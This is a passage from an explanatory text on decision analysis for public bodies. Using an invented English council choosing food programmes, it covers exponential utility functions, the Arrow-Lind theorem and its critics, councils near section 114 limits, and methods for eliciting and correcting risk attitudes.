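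The analyst should ask this question about one attribute at a time. Abbas solves the equation for several attributes together, with a separate fixed amount added to each. The solutions are a weighted sum of linear functions and a product of exponentials. A weighted sum of exponentials is excluded because avoiding 20 extra admissions in every outcome makes each further admission avoided worth about 15 per cent less, while a point of attainment keeps its value. The officer's attitude to gambles on admissions stays the same, but the officer would now give up more avoided admissions for a point of attainment.

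### Harms and the sign of c

The council could instead count the admissions that still occur, from 0 to 100, so that less is better. Call this number z. Since x = R − z, substituting into the formula and multiplying top and bottom by e^(cR) gives the version for a harm:

u(z) = (e^(cR) − e^(cz)) / (e^(cR) − 1).

This is the same function on a reversed scale, so 50 admissions still have a utility of 0.60.

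The sign of the exponent is a common source of error. On the harm scale −u″/u′ equals −c, so a risk-averse officer has a negative ratio. An analyst who remembers only that risk aversion goes with e^(−cx) might write

u(z) = (e^(−cz) − e^(−cR)) / (1 − e^(−cR)).

This function also falls from 1 to 0, so checking its end points would not reveal the mistake. But it gives 50 admissions a utility of 0.40 instead of 0.60. An even chance of 0 or 100 admissions is as bad as a certain 60 under the correct function, but only as bad as a certain 40 under the wrong one. The wrong function therefore represents a risk-averse officer as risk-seeking, and the council would choose the gamble over a certain 50.

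A quick check is to calculate the utility halfway along the scale. For a risk-averse person, it must be above 0.5, whichever end of the scale is best. The check also matters for cost, because the best level on the council's cost scale is £0.

### Normally distributed results

Forecasts often take the form of a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Exponential utility then gives a simple certainty equivalent. The average of e^(−cX) is the integral of e^(−cx) times the bell curve, whose exponent is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²). Completing the square in the combined exponent gives

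−cx − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) = −cμ + c²σ²/2 − (x − μ + cσ²)²/(2σ²).

The last term belongs to another bell curve with the same standard deviation and its centre at μ − cσ². The area under that curve is 1, so what remains is E[e^(−cX)] = e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2). Setting this equal to e^(−cs) and solving for s gives

certainty equivalent = μ − cσ²/2.

The officer takes the mean and subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose one programme should avoid 50 admissions on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another should avoid 53 with a standard deviation of 30. With c = 0.00822 they are worth

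- 50 − 0.00822 × 100/2 = 49.6 sure admissions avoided, and
- 53 − 0.00822 × 900/2 = 49.3 sure admissions avoided.

The second programme's standard deviation is three times the first's, so its penalty is nine times as large, 3.7 admissions against 0.4. The officer should narrowly prefer the first programme, but with a linear utility function would prefer the second by 3 admissions.

The ranking is sensitive to small changes in the officer's answer. The two programmes are equally good at c = 0.0075, which describes an officer who values an even chance of 0 or 100 admissions at 40.8 instead of 40, and few officials could answer that precisely.

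The bell curve also extends beyond the ends of the scale, giving the second programme roughly a 10 per cent chance of a result below 0 or above 100. If the analyst counts results below 0 as 0 and those above 100 as 100, that programme's certainty equivalent rises to about 49.6, and the two programmes are practically equal. The formula can still be used for the first programme, because its mean is five standard deviations from either end of the scale.

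Abbas derives a similar formula for an official who, like the officer who preferred lottery B, applies one exponential function to the total of two attributes. The penalty then depends on the variance of the total, which is larger when the two results rise and fall together. With a separate exponential function for each attribute, correlation has no effect.

### The case for linear cost

An analyst who uses a linear utility function for cost assumes that the council is indifferent between a programme costing £5 million for certain and one with an even chance of costing nothing or £10 million. Few people would be indifferent if the money were their own. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the best-known argument that a government should be, in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970). They argued that when the public bears the risks of an investment,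 "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner, 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*).

The argument depends on how the cost of risk shrinks when people share it. Suppose the cost of a programme has a standard deviation of σ and n taxpayers share it equally, so that each bears a risk with a standard deviation of σ/n. If each taxpayer has a risk aversion coefficient of a for money, then by the formula above the risk costs each of them aσ²/(2n²). The total for all n taxpayers is aσ²/(2n), which approaches 0 as n grows.

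For example, let σ be £2 million and a be 0.0001 per pound. If 5,000 people share the risk, it costs them £40,000 in total. If 500,000 people share it, the total is £400, so the council would lose almost nothing by considering only the average cost.

Governments also pool the risks of many projects, so good and bad results partly cancel out, but that is a separate argument. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, attributes this argument to Arrow and Lind. However, in the passage Gardner quotes, they say their result comes from spreading risk, not from pooling investments.

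A second reason for linear cost, which doesn't depend on taxpayers, is that almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and £10 million may be a small part of a council's budget. Suppose the council spends £500 million a year and its utility is the logarithm of what is left for other services. An even chance of a programme costing £0 or £10 million is then as bad as a sure cost of about £5,025,000. The council would pay only about £25,000 above the expected £5 million to remove the risk, which is less than the likely error in most cost estimates.

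### Critics of Arrow and Lind

The risk-spreading calculation leaves out taxpayers' other income. If a programme tends to cost more when people are already poorer, the risk it adds for each person includes the covariance between its cost and their other income, a measure of how far the two move together. Each person's share of that covariance is proportional to 1/n, so the total over n people does not shrink. Gollier points out that Arrow and Lind themselves limited their theorem to projects without this covariance, but that many readers took it to cover every public project. It does not cover most projects, because they pay more when the economy does well.

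Gollier estimates what governments lose by ignoring this. In a model economy where everyone uses one discount rate for all investments, regardless of risk, the loss is equivalent to about 15 per cent of wealth if that rate is the average cost of capital. The loss rises to 45 per cent with the risk-free rate if only 60 per cent of the projects that pass the test get funding. Nearly every government that publishes a discount rate ignores project risk, including Britain's, which has used 3.5 per cent since 2003. France is the exception. The estimates cover all investment in a model with occasional economic disasters, so they don't show that a council makes a serious error by treating utility as linear over £10 million.

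They do show which risks deserve attention. Hunger probably rises in a recession, so a food programme open to anyone in need would cost most when local incomes and council revenue are low. Linear utility makes such a programme look too cheap. But the programme's benefits also come when people need them most, and Gollier observes that standard appraisal also ignores the value of this kind of insurance. An additive function with no attribute for local income omits both effects.

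Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, dispute a different part of the argument, Arrow and Lind's assumption that the government collects all the benefits of a project, pays all the costs and passes the difference on to taxpayers in tiny shares. They object that benefits often go to a small group, that a public good does not divide into smaller shares as the population grows, and that some projects have to grow with the population. This limits the theorem to money. Even if half a million taxpayers share the cost of a school meals programme, a child who becomes malnourished because the programme failed bears all of that harm.

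Their main objection is that a government that must balance its books has to change either taxes or spending when a project goes over budget, and either change affects some people more than others. A person's income without the project can then be related to the project's effect on that income, even if the project's total return is unrelated to anyone's earnings. Foldes and Rees show that, apart from some unrealistic cases, their proof of the theorem requires that the project's income is untaxed and that none of it pays for public spending. They conclude that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. They also note that the tax system may sometimes offset people's other risks, in which case ignoring it would undervalue public projects.

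This criticism applies well to English councils. They can't raise council tax beyond a set limit without a referendum, so overspending on food will often mean cuts elsewhere. A family that loses a service may bear far more of the risk than the average taxpayer.

### Councils near the legal limit

Utility is least likely to be linear in cost when a council is close to running out of money. English councils may not spend more than their income for the year. As the Institute for Government's *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices* explains, a finance officer who expects a council to do so must issue a section 114 notice. The council then can't take on new spending without the finance officer's permission, and its leaders must meet within 21 days to decide how to balance the budget. The institute's timeline shows two notices before 2018 and twelve from 2018 to November 2023, several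 of them from councils that had already issued one.

The number of notices understates how many councils are near the limit, because ministers often let a struggling council borrow or sell assets to pay for daily services. The government's list, *Exceptional Financial Support for local authorities for 2026-27*, shows about £1.5 billion of such support agreed in principle for 36 councils, ranging from under £1 million for the Isles of Scilly to £121 million for Shropshire. Local Government Lawyer's *Government confirms 35 councils to receive £1.5bn in exceptional financial support* gives the previous year's number as 29.

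More councils may follow. In a Local Government Association (LGA) survey, 34 per cent of responding councils had applied for support, or thought they were likely to, for at least one year up to 2028/29. *York council may seek government help over £32m budget gap* (Eichler, 2026) reports that York has a gap of £32.3 million and may have to ask for support. Debts from special educational needs add to the pressure. *£10.4bn SEND deficit looms as councils face section 114 risk* (Ford, 2026) reports that one in ten councils in another survey thought they might have to issue a notice even if the government extended its relief on those debts to 2028.

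Suppose the invented council can spend another £6 million this year before its finance officer has to issue a notice. One food programme costs £5 million for certain. A second, with the same benefits, has an even chance of costing £2 million or £7.5 million. The second costs £4.75 million on average, so it is better by £250,000 under a linear utility function. But it has an even chance of leading to a notice. If the officers think a notice is worse than losing £500,000, they should choose the first.

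An exponential cost function represents this poorly. It applies the officers' caution to the whole scale, so it would also penalise a gamble between £1 million and £3 million, which can't cause a notice. The analyst can instead keep cost linear and add "a notice this year" as a separate attribute, covering only the harm beyond the money spent. The chance of a notice depends on the whole budget, so the analyst would need the council's financial forecast as well as the programme's. Government support makes the limit less abrupt, because the council may be able to borrow in order to exceed it, but the council then has to repay the loan with interest.

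### The case for exponential benefits

Analysts often use linear utilities for benefits because they are convenient. Strong, Shenvi and colleagues (2021), in *Building A Bayesian Decision Support System for Evaluating COVID-19 Countermeasure Strategies*, worked through an example based on British policy in which strategies switched between no, partial and complete lockdown over 40 weeks. They expected a real decision maker's marginal utilities to be risk averse, but made them linear for simplicity, so that only the average of each uncertain quantity mattered. That was reasonable for an illustration, but in a real choice assuming linearity can determine which option is preferred, as in the example of the programmes avoiding 50 and 53 admissions.

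An exponential function allows for risk aversion but requires one extra number. It is easy to compute with because the average of e^(−cX) has a known formula for many standard distributions. Admissions, for example, are counts, which are often modelled with a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A programme with a Poisson mean of 50 is worth 50(1 − e^(−c))/c, or 49.8 sure admissions.

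Another advantage is that an officer can value independent results separately. If two programmes avoid admissions independently, their combined certainty equivalent is the sum of their individual certainty equivalents. The officer can therefore judge the risk of a new meals scheme without knowing what the council's other health programmes will achieve.

This convenience comes from assuming that risk aversion is the same at every level, but the evidence on money is against that assumption. Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), had people choose between pairs of lotteries and then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. Subjects became much more risk averse when the larger prizes were real, but a function in which absolute risk aversion falls as the amount rises fitted their choices well. The increase made little difference when the prizes were hypothetical,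 so interviews with officials, where the stakes are always hypothetical, may miss such changes in risk aversion. The subjects were playing for their own money, so the result is only indirect evidence about how an officer thinks about hospital admissions.

The usual alternative is a power function, u(x) = (x/R)^b, with b between 0 and 1 for a risk-averse person. Its absolute risk aversion is (1 − b)/x, which falls as x rises. To test for this form, the analyst asks the official about multiplying the prizes instead of adding to them. Abbas shows that if multiplying every prize by a number multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same number, the function is a power or a logarithm. If an official values an even chance of 0 or 100 admissions at 40, then c = 0.00822 for the exponential function and b = 0.76 for the power function, but the two functions give different certainty equivalents for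 other gambles.

| Even chance of avoiding | Linear | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 admissions | 50 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 0 or 20 admissions | 10 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 80 or 100 admissions | 90 | 89.6 | 89.9 |

The difference is largest near zero. An officer who would accept 8 avoided admissions for certain in place of an even chance of 0 or 20, but insists on nearly 90 in place of an even chance of 80 or 100, has preferences closer to a power function. But a power function depends on where the scale starts. Admissions avoided are measured from a forecast, so if the analyst revises the forecast, every x changes. Under a power function, though not under an exponential, that revision changes the officer's implied attitude to a given gamble. A logarithm can't be used on a scale that includes 0, where its value is minus infinity. For a benefit measured from a forecast, the exponential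 is therefore the better default, unless the officer's answers near zero clearly contradict it.

Targets are harder to accommodate. Suppose a statutory target requires the council to avoid at least 60 admissions, and the officers care only about meeting it. The programme with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 has a 16 per cent chance of success, and the one with a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 30 has a 41 per cent chance, so they would choose the riskier programme. If the target were 40, the chances would be 84 and 67 per cent, and they would choose the safer one. The officers seek risk when the target is unlikely to be met and avoid it when the target is likely to be met. No exponential function can represent this change, because c has the same sign along the whole scale.

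The analyst should find out whether the officers really value the target before drawing a curve with a jump in it. Abbas warns that setting a target on each of several attributes can contradict an organisation's own values. If the council had to avoid 60 admissions and close the attainment gap by 4 points, a programme that avoided 59 admissions and closed the gap by 10 points would fail, though most officers would think it better than one that just met both targets. If missing the target brings a real penalty, such as a loss of funding, the analyst can include the penalty as an outcome and keep a smooth curve for the admissions themselves. If the target is only a management device, the analyst should leave it out of the utility function.

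### Equal risks and catastrophes

When the attribute is a number of deaths, a curved utility function also has consequences for fairness. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that someone who wants individual risks to be as equal as possible must be risk seeking in the number of deaths.

Suppose two people face independent risks of death, p and q, and that utility depends only on how many of them die. Both die with probability pq, exactly one with probability p + q − 2pq, and neither otherwise. The expected utility is

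u(0) + (p + q)[u(1) − u(0)] + pq[u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0)].

Making the two risks more equal while keeping their sum fixed leaves the first two terms unchanged but raises the product pq. For example, risks of 0.2 and 0 have a product of 0, while two risks of 0.1 have a product of 0.01. For someone who prefers the equal risks, u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0) must therefore be greater than 0. The second death then lowers utility by less than the first, so the person would prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one death for certain. The same argument applies whatever number of other people die, so each additional death lowers utility by less than the one before.

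Equal risks make the number of deaths more variable. With risks of 0.2 and 0, there is a 20 per cent chance of one death and no chance of two. With two risks of 0.1, there is an 18 per cent chance of one death and a 1 per cent chance of two. The average is 0.2 deaths in both cases.

Many people also want to avoid catastrophes. They would prefer a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths to a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths, although both average one death. Holding this preference consistently requires risk aversion in the number of deaths, while a preference for equal risks requires risk seeking. No utility function of the number of deaths alone can express both preferences, and a linear one expresses neither.

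The same mathematics applies to malnutrition admissions, so the council's risk-averse function ranks unequal risks slightly above equal ones. Suppose either that 1,000 children each have a 10 per cent risk of admission, or that half of them have a 20 per cent risk and the others none. The average is 100 admissions in both cases. With c = 0.00822, the unequal arrangement ranks higher by the equivalent of only 0.04 of an admission, and any concern for fairness would outweigh that. Shared shocks matter far more. A jump in food prices that affects every family at once could produce a standard deviation of 30 admissions, and the officer would accept 3.7 more admissions on average to remove that risk.

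Officials can consistently want both fairness and protection from disaster, because they care about who bears the risk as well as how many people suffer. The analyst can represent this by adding an attribute for exposure, such as the highest risk of admission in any part of the council's area. The function for the number of admissions can then stay risk averse, but the officers would have to repeat the independence tests with the new attribute.

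## Eliciting the curvature of each marginal function

The exponential function has one unknown, the coefficient c, so a single answer from an official determines the curve for an attribute. Analysts usually ask for a certainty equivalent, which here is the sure number of avoided admissions that the official considers as good as a coin toss between 0 and 100, with attainment, disorder and cost held fixed.

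### The certainty-equivalent interview

Few people can name that number at once, so the analyst finds it by offering a series of choices. The council's officer prefers the coin toss to a sure 10 admissions avoided, but prefers a sure 80 to the coin toss. The officer then chooses the coin toss over a sure 20, 30 or 35, but takes a sure 60, 50 or 45. At 40 the officer can't choose, so the analyst records 40. Alternating between low and high offers guards against the influence of a starting number. Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, found that explicit anchors could change both the size and direction of people's bias.

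The officer's indifference means that u(40) = ½. Putting the exponential formula into this equation and multiplying by its denominator gives

1 − e^(−40c) = ½(1 − e^(−100c)).

The analyst solves this equation by trial and error. The search has to start away from c = 0, which satisfies the equation whatever the officer answers. A certainty equivalent is roughly the mean minus c times half the variance, and this gives a first guess. The coin toss has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so 40 ≈ 50 − 1,250c and c ≈ 0.008. At that value the left side is 0.2739 and the right side is 0.2753, so c is slightly too small. At 0.0085 the sides are 0.2882 and 0.2863, so c is too large. Interpolating gives c ≈ 0.00822.

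The officer answers the same question about attainment and disorder.

| Even chance of | Equally good sure level | c | c × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 admissions avoided | 40 | 0.00822 | 0.82 |
| 0 or 10 points closed | 3.5 | 0.128 | 1.28 |
| 0 or 5 incidents avoided | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.80 |

The last column depends only on the answer as a share of the range, so an analyst can prepare the conversion in advance for any attribute. An answer of 45 per cent of the range gives 0.40, and an answer of 25 per cent gives 2.44. This officer is most cautious about disorder. Incidents of disorder are counted in whole numbers, so the analyst asks about two years together, comparing 3 incidents avoided for certain with an even chance of avoiding 0 or 10. For cost, an answer of £5 million confirms that the utility function is a straight line.

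Small differences in the answer matter. If the officer had said 39, c would be 0.0091, and if 41, it would be 0.0074. If the officer can't narrow the answer beyond 38 to 42, c could be anywhere from 0.0065 to 0.0100. The safer and riskier health programmes, which avoid 50 and 53 admissions on average, tie at a value of c inside that range, so the analyst should report that the officer's answers don't show which is better on health.

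### Checking the fit

An exponential curve can fit any single answer exactly, so one answer can't show whether the curve has the right shape. To check the shape, the analyst needs to ask about two more coin tosses, one between 0 and 50 admissions avoided and one between 50 and 100. If the exponential curve with c = 0.00822 is right, the officer should answer about 22.4 and 72.4.

Suppose the officer answers 24 and 68 instead, which are 1 below the average of the lower gamble and 7 below the average of the upper one. Taken separately, these answers give c = 0.0032 and c = 0.024, so the officer is far more cautious at high levels than at low ones. A power function would fit even worse, because it predicts answers of 20 and 74.

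The officer's answers are still consistent with each other, however. A curve with utilities of 0.305 at 24, 0.50 at 40, 0.61 at 50 and 0.805 at 68 fits all three exactly. It is nearly straight up to 68 and about half as steep after that. The officer may doubt that avoiding more than about 70 admissions is possible, or may have a target in mind. The analyst should ask for the reason. If the officer stands by the answers, the analyst should drop the exponential and join the points above with straight lines.

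Smaller inconsistencies are normal. Suppose the three answers are 40, 23 and 71, which separately imply c = 0.0082, 0.0064 and 0.0130. Their simple average is 0.0092, but it gives too much weight to the narrow gambles, because an error of one admission changes c by about 0.0033 on the lower half and only about 0.0009 on the full range. It is better to choose the c that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the stated and predicted certainty equivalents. Here c is 0.0084, which predicts 39.8, 22.4 and 72.4.

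The analyst still has to check the individual gaps. The same procedure applied to 40, 24 and 68 gives a plausible-looking c of 0.0088, but that curve predicts 72.3 where the officer said 68.

The extra questions use fixed end points to avoid a problem that arises when analysts split the range at the officer's own answer, as many do, asking about 0 or 40 and then 40 or 100. An error in the first answer then carries over into all the later ones. McCord and de Neufville listed this as one of three drawbacks of the standard methods in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986). The other two were that the curve depends on which probabilities the analyst uses, and that constant changes of range and reference point distort the answers.

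### Three other questions

The *probability-equivalent* method is the standard gamble applied to one attribute. The analyst asks what chance of avoiding 100 admissions, and otherwise avoiding none, would be as good as avoiding 40 for certain. An officer who gave 40 as the certainty equivalent of the coin toss should answer 50 per cent.

McCord and de Neufville's *lottery-equivalent* method removes the sure outcome. The analyst offers a 50 per cent chance of avoiding 40 admissions and asks what chance of avoiding 100 would be as good. Both lotteries otherwise avoid no admissions. If the officer answers q, then ½u(40) = q, so u(40) = 2q. The consistent answer here is 25 per cent.

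Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed the *trade-off* method, which doesn't use the size of the probability at all. A coin decides the results of two programmes. Programme B avoids 20 admissions on heads and 10 on tails. Programme A avoids none on tails, and the officer states how many it would have to avoid on heads to be as good as B. Suppose the answer is 32. The analyst then raises B's result on heads from 20 to 32 and repeats the question, and the officer answers 45. The two answers mean that

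½u(32) + ½u(0) = ½u(20) + ½u(10), and
½u(45) + ½u(0) = ½u(32) + ½u(10).

Rearranging the equations gives u(32) − u(20) = u(10) − u(0) and u(45) − u(32) = u(10) − u(0), so the step from 20 to 32 adds as much utility as the step from 32 to 45. For an officer with c near 0.00822, further questions extend the sequence to 60, 77 and 96. Since 45 is halfway in utility between 20 and 77, the analyst can find c from the same kind of equation as before. The result is 0.0087 because the answers are rounded to whole admissions.

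Suppose the officer gives heads a weight of w, not necessarily one half, and tails a weight of 1 − w. Each equation becomes w × (the step on heads) = (1 − w) × [u(10) − u(0)]. The right-hand side is the same every time, so the steps are still equal. An event of unknown probability, such as a mild winter, could replace the coin, provided the officer's view of its likelihood stays the same throughout. In some theories the weight depends on whether heads is the better or the worse result, so the analyst keeps heads as the better result in every question, as in this example.

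The method can also test whether the marginal utility function is exponential. If it is, and 20, 32 and 45 are equally spaced in utility, then 40, 52 and 65 should be too. To check this, the analyst starts again at 40, adjusts the results on tails until the first step is 12, and sees whether the next step is 13.

Trade-off questions are harder to answer than certainty-equivalent ones because the officer has to compare two gambles. Trade-off questions also reuse earlier answers, which McCord and de Neufville wanted to avoid.

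### How far the methods disagree

Experiments since the early 1980s have found that the four questions produce different curves, which would not happen if people followed expected utility exactly. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, re-examined published utility curves for money, 28 of which had a clear curvature below and above a target. In studies that used certainty equivalents, 16 of 17 curves showed risk seeking below the target. In studies that used probability equivalents, 9 of 11 showed risk aversion there. These were different people in different studies, so the contrast could have had other causes. The published version of the paper, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), supported the contrast with experiments and showed that people's answers also depended on the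 probabilities and amounts in the gamble, whether it mixed gains with losses, whether they were taking on a risk or handing it over, and the story around it.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, then ran four experiments in which the same people answered one kind of question and later a matching question of the other kind. For example, someone who had valued an even chance of 0 or 100 at 40 would later be asked what chance of 100, rather than 0, was as good as a certain 40. The consistent answer is 50 per cent, even for a person who misjudges probabilities, because they would distort the 50 per cent in the same way both times. The answers conflicted seriously in all four experiments. Random error can produce a bias, but not the kind they observed.

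Their explanation was that people change what they treat as the starting point. In a probability-equivalent question, the sure 40 stays fixed while the chance varies, so people think of the 40 as already theirs. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain 60 and a risk of losing 40. Most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so they ask for a high chance of winning before they accept.

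Wakker and Deneffe measured how large the differences can be. They asked 54 students and medical residents, 41 of whom gave usable answers, to imagine needing one of two operations, with survival depending on which of two diseases they had. The trade-off questions divided each person's range of survival times into four steps of equal utility, so the probability equivalents of the three levels in between should have been 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Among the 20 people who also answered the probability-equivalent questions, the averages were 54, 70 and 88 per cent. The certainty equivalents also implied more risk aversion than the trade-offs, but the difference was smaller. Fitting an exponential to the average answers in the middle of the range puts c times the range at roughly 0.34 with trade-offs, 0.89 with certainty equivalents and 2.0 with probability equivalents. On the council's admissions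 scale, c would be 0.0034, 0.0089 and 0.020 respectively.

A parallel experiment on investments, with 36 usable subjects, produced smaller differences. The probability equivalents averaged 36, 56 and 79 per cent, and the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the trade-offs. The trade-offs showed about the same curvature for money as for years of life. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that people's greater caution about life came from departures from expected utility rather than from a more curved utility function. If the same is true of hospital admissions, a standard question would exaggerate c most for a council's health attribute.

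Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, compared five methods on 65 economics students, in sessions at least a week apart. One health state involved some difficulty with walking and self-care, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. When students compared 24 years in that state with a gamble between 24 years in full health and death, the median answer implied a utility of 0.68. When the 24 years in that state were offered as only a 35 per cent chance, the median answer implied 0.49. The two methods that compared one gamble with another agreed, as long as the analysis treated extra years of life as equally valuable. The three methods that included a sure outcome disagreed with those two and mostly with one another.

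Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, similarly found that expected utility described their subjects well when every option was risky, but failed close to certainty for about 40 per cent of them. This evidence favours lottery-equivalent or trade-off questions, at least as a check on the certainty equivalent.

### Probability weighting and corrections

A leading explanation for part of the disagreement is that people don't treat a 50 per cent chance as 50 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) built this into cumulative prospect theory, in which a person replaces each probability p with a decision weight. Their formula for the weight is

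w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains. It raises small probabilities and lowers medium and large ones. A 50 per cent chance of the better result gets a weight of 0.42.

An officer may value every avoided admission equally, so that their utility function has no curvature, but treat a 50 per cent chance as 42 per cent. This officer values the coin toss between 0 and 100 at 0.42 × 100 = 42. An analyst who assumes expected utility solves 1 − e^(−42c) = ½(1 − e^(−100c)) and records c ≈ 0.0065, when the correct value is 0.

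The two follow-up questions can expose the mistake, but only if the analyst compares the answers with the original one. This officer values a toss between 0 and 50 at 21 and one between 50 and 100 at 71. These values differ by exactly 50, so the officer passes the test for constant risk aversion, but an exponential with c = 0.0065 predicts 23 and 73. Trade-off questions would avoid the mistake. Starting from 20, the officer would ask for about 13.8 more admissions at every step, because 0.42 × 13.8 is about 0.58 × 10, and the equal steps would show that the marginal utility function is linear.

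*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed correcting the answers by formula. Suppose an officer gives 40 as the certainty equivalent of the coin toss but, when asked for a probability equivalent, requires a 70 per cent chance of 100 to give up a sure 40. Under expected utility, these answers imply two utilities for 40 admissions, 0.50 and 0.70, and two values of c, 0.0082 and 0.026.

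For the certainty equivalent, the correction replaces the probability with its weight, so u(40) = w(0.5) = 0.42. For the probability equivalent, it treats the sure 40 as the starting point and counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, which was Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate. The weights are 0.534 for a 70 per cent chance of a gain and 0.328 for a 30 per cent chance of a loss, with γ = 0.69 for losses. Indifference then means that

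0.534 × [1 − u(40)] = 2.25 × 0.328 × u(40),

which also gives u(40) = 0.42. The conflict disappears, and c falls to about 0.0017. At that value the riskier programme, with its average of 53, is worth 52.2 sure admissions avoided and the safer one 49.9, so the correction reverses the council's narrow preference for the safer programme.

In Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods. In the later comparison of five methods, correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's values still left four to seven of the ten pairs of methods significantly different, depending on the health state and the number of years, and made the lottery-equivalent utilities too high. Bleichrodt and colleagues got closer agreement by estimating new values from their own data, but a council with a dozen answers from one officer can't do that reliably. Andreoni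 and Sprenger's results are also strong evidence against probability weighting as the explanation, although they support avoiding sure outcomes.

Calling the adjusted c a correction suggests that the officer has a true c that the interview failed to reach. Sugden (2022) disputes this in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, arguing that there is no evidence for such hidden preferences. Someone who accepts a gamble described in terms of gains but rejects it when the description suggests a loss has not necessarily made a mistake either time. Sugden prefers to see the procedure as a way for public decision-makers to build a consistent measure that stays close to what people say, using standards of rationality that they openly adopt for public decisions. On that reading, the council should publish a corrected c as its own judgement.

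Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their formulas only when the analyst can't discuss the inconsistencies with the person. An analyst can usually discuss them with a council officer. The analyst can show the officer that the two answers imply utilities of 0.50 and 0.70 for the same result, explain how each question may have influenced the answer, and ask which answer the officer would defend. If the officer can't decide, the analyst should rank the policies with both the stated and the corrected c.

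### When officials answer

Most of these experiments used students, but professional experience doesn't seem to remove the biases. *Do financial professionals behave according to prospect theory?* (2013) tested private bankers and fund managers and found clear support for the theory. The task is also possible with public policy attributes. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987), people assessed air pollution policies by their cost to consumers and the illness and deaths that remained, and their direct assessments were quite stable over two weeks. Stable assessments can still be biased, though, since a person can repeat the same bias.

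Officials, unlike students, answer on behalf of residents but may bear some of the consequences themselves. An officer whose programme avoids no admissions may face a hostile committee meeting or lose a promotion. The officer might therefore call a sure 40 as good as the coin toss, whereas residents would want a sure 46. The first answer gives c = 0.0082 and the second gives c = 0.0032, and these values lead to different choices between the safer and the riskier programme. Career concerns can also make officials more willing to take risks, for example if they need a conspicuous success before an election.

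The analyst can test for this by changing the circumstances in the question but not the outcomes. For example, the analyst can ask what the officer would answer if a different department ran the programme, or if nobody would ever know who had chosen it, and what the officer would advise another council to do. If the sure number rises from 40 to 46, the difference probably reflects personal exposure, and the utility function should use 46. Some caution about failure may be legitimate, because a visible failure could damage residents' trust in the council. If the officers want to count that harm, it belongs in a separate attribute, like the harm from a section 114 notice, rather than in a larger c for admissions.

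As in the test of value independence, the analyst should also describe some outcomes as admissions suffered. Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to be risk averse about likely gains but risk seeking about likely losses. If answers differ widely between the two descriptions, the analyst has reason to discuss the question again before fitting anything.

### Eliciting a curve without assuming its shape

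Some recent methods do not assume a formula for the curve, such as an exponential or power function. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that more is never worse, and approximates the curve with straight segments between a set of levels. If the levels for admissions are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the unknowns are the utility gains over the four segments, which sum to 1.

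Each choice the officer makes then rules out some combinations. If the officer prefers the coin toss between 0 and 100 to a sure 25, the first 25 admissions must add less than ½. If the officer prefers a sure 50 to the toss, the first 50 must add more than ½. The possible combinations form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and each answer removes part of it. The method chooses the next question using the centre of the solid and the direction in which it is longest, which is where the analyst knows least. It also adds the outcomes used in the questions as new levels, so that the segments can follow the curve more closely.

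The result is a set of possible curves. A cautious decision maker can choose the policy whose expected utility is highest under the least favourable curve in the set. This can be too cautious, so Zhang and colleagues let the analyst give more weight to curves near the centre.

This would suit the officer who answered 24 and 68, whose curve bends where no standard formula would. But the method assumes that choices follow expected utility, and its questions compare a risky option with a certain one, which is where people depart from expected utility most. If an officer treats a 50 per cent chance as 42 per cent, the method would produce a precise estimate of the wrong curve. For a single officer with an hour to spare, three certainty equivalents and a few trade-off questions are probably a better use of the time.

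Studies with many participants need shorter interviews. For example, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed eleven stakeholders about the energy supply of a German university campus and used their preferences to evaluate 691 possible systems. A quick way to get a curve in such an interview is to ask for one or a few midpoints of value and fit an exponential to them. The officer names the number of admissions m for which going from 0 to m is as great an improvement as going from m to 100. The question involves no gamble, and the arithmetic is the same as for a certainty equivalent.

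However, the resulting c has a different meaning, because a midpoint measures strength of preference (how much one improvement matters compared with another), not attitude to risk. Suppose the council's officer gives a midpoint of 45 but a certainty equivalent of 40. The midpoint gives c ≈ 0.0040 and the certainty equivalent gives c ≈ 0.0082. With c ≈ 0.0040, the riskier programme is equivalent to 51.2 sure admissions and the safer one to 49.8, but with c ≈ 0.0082 the safer one is slightly ahead.

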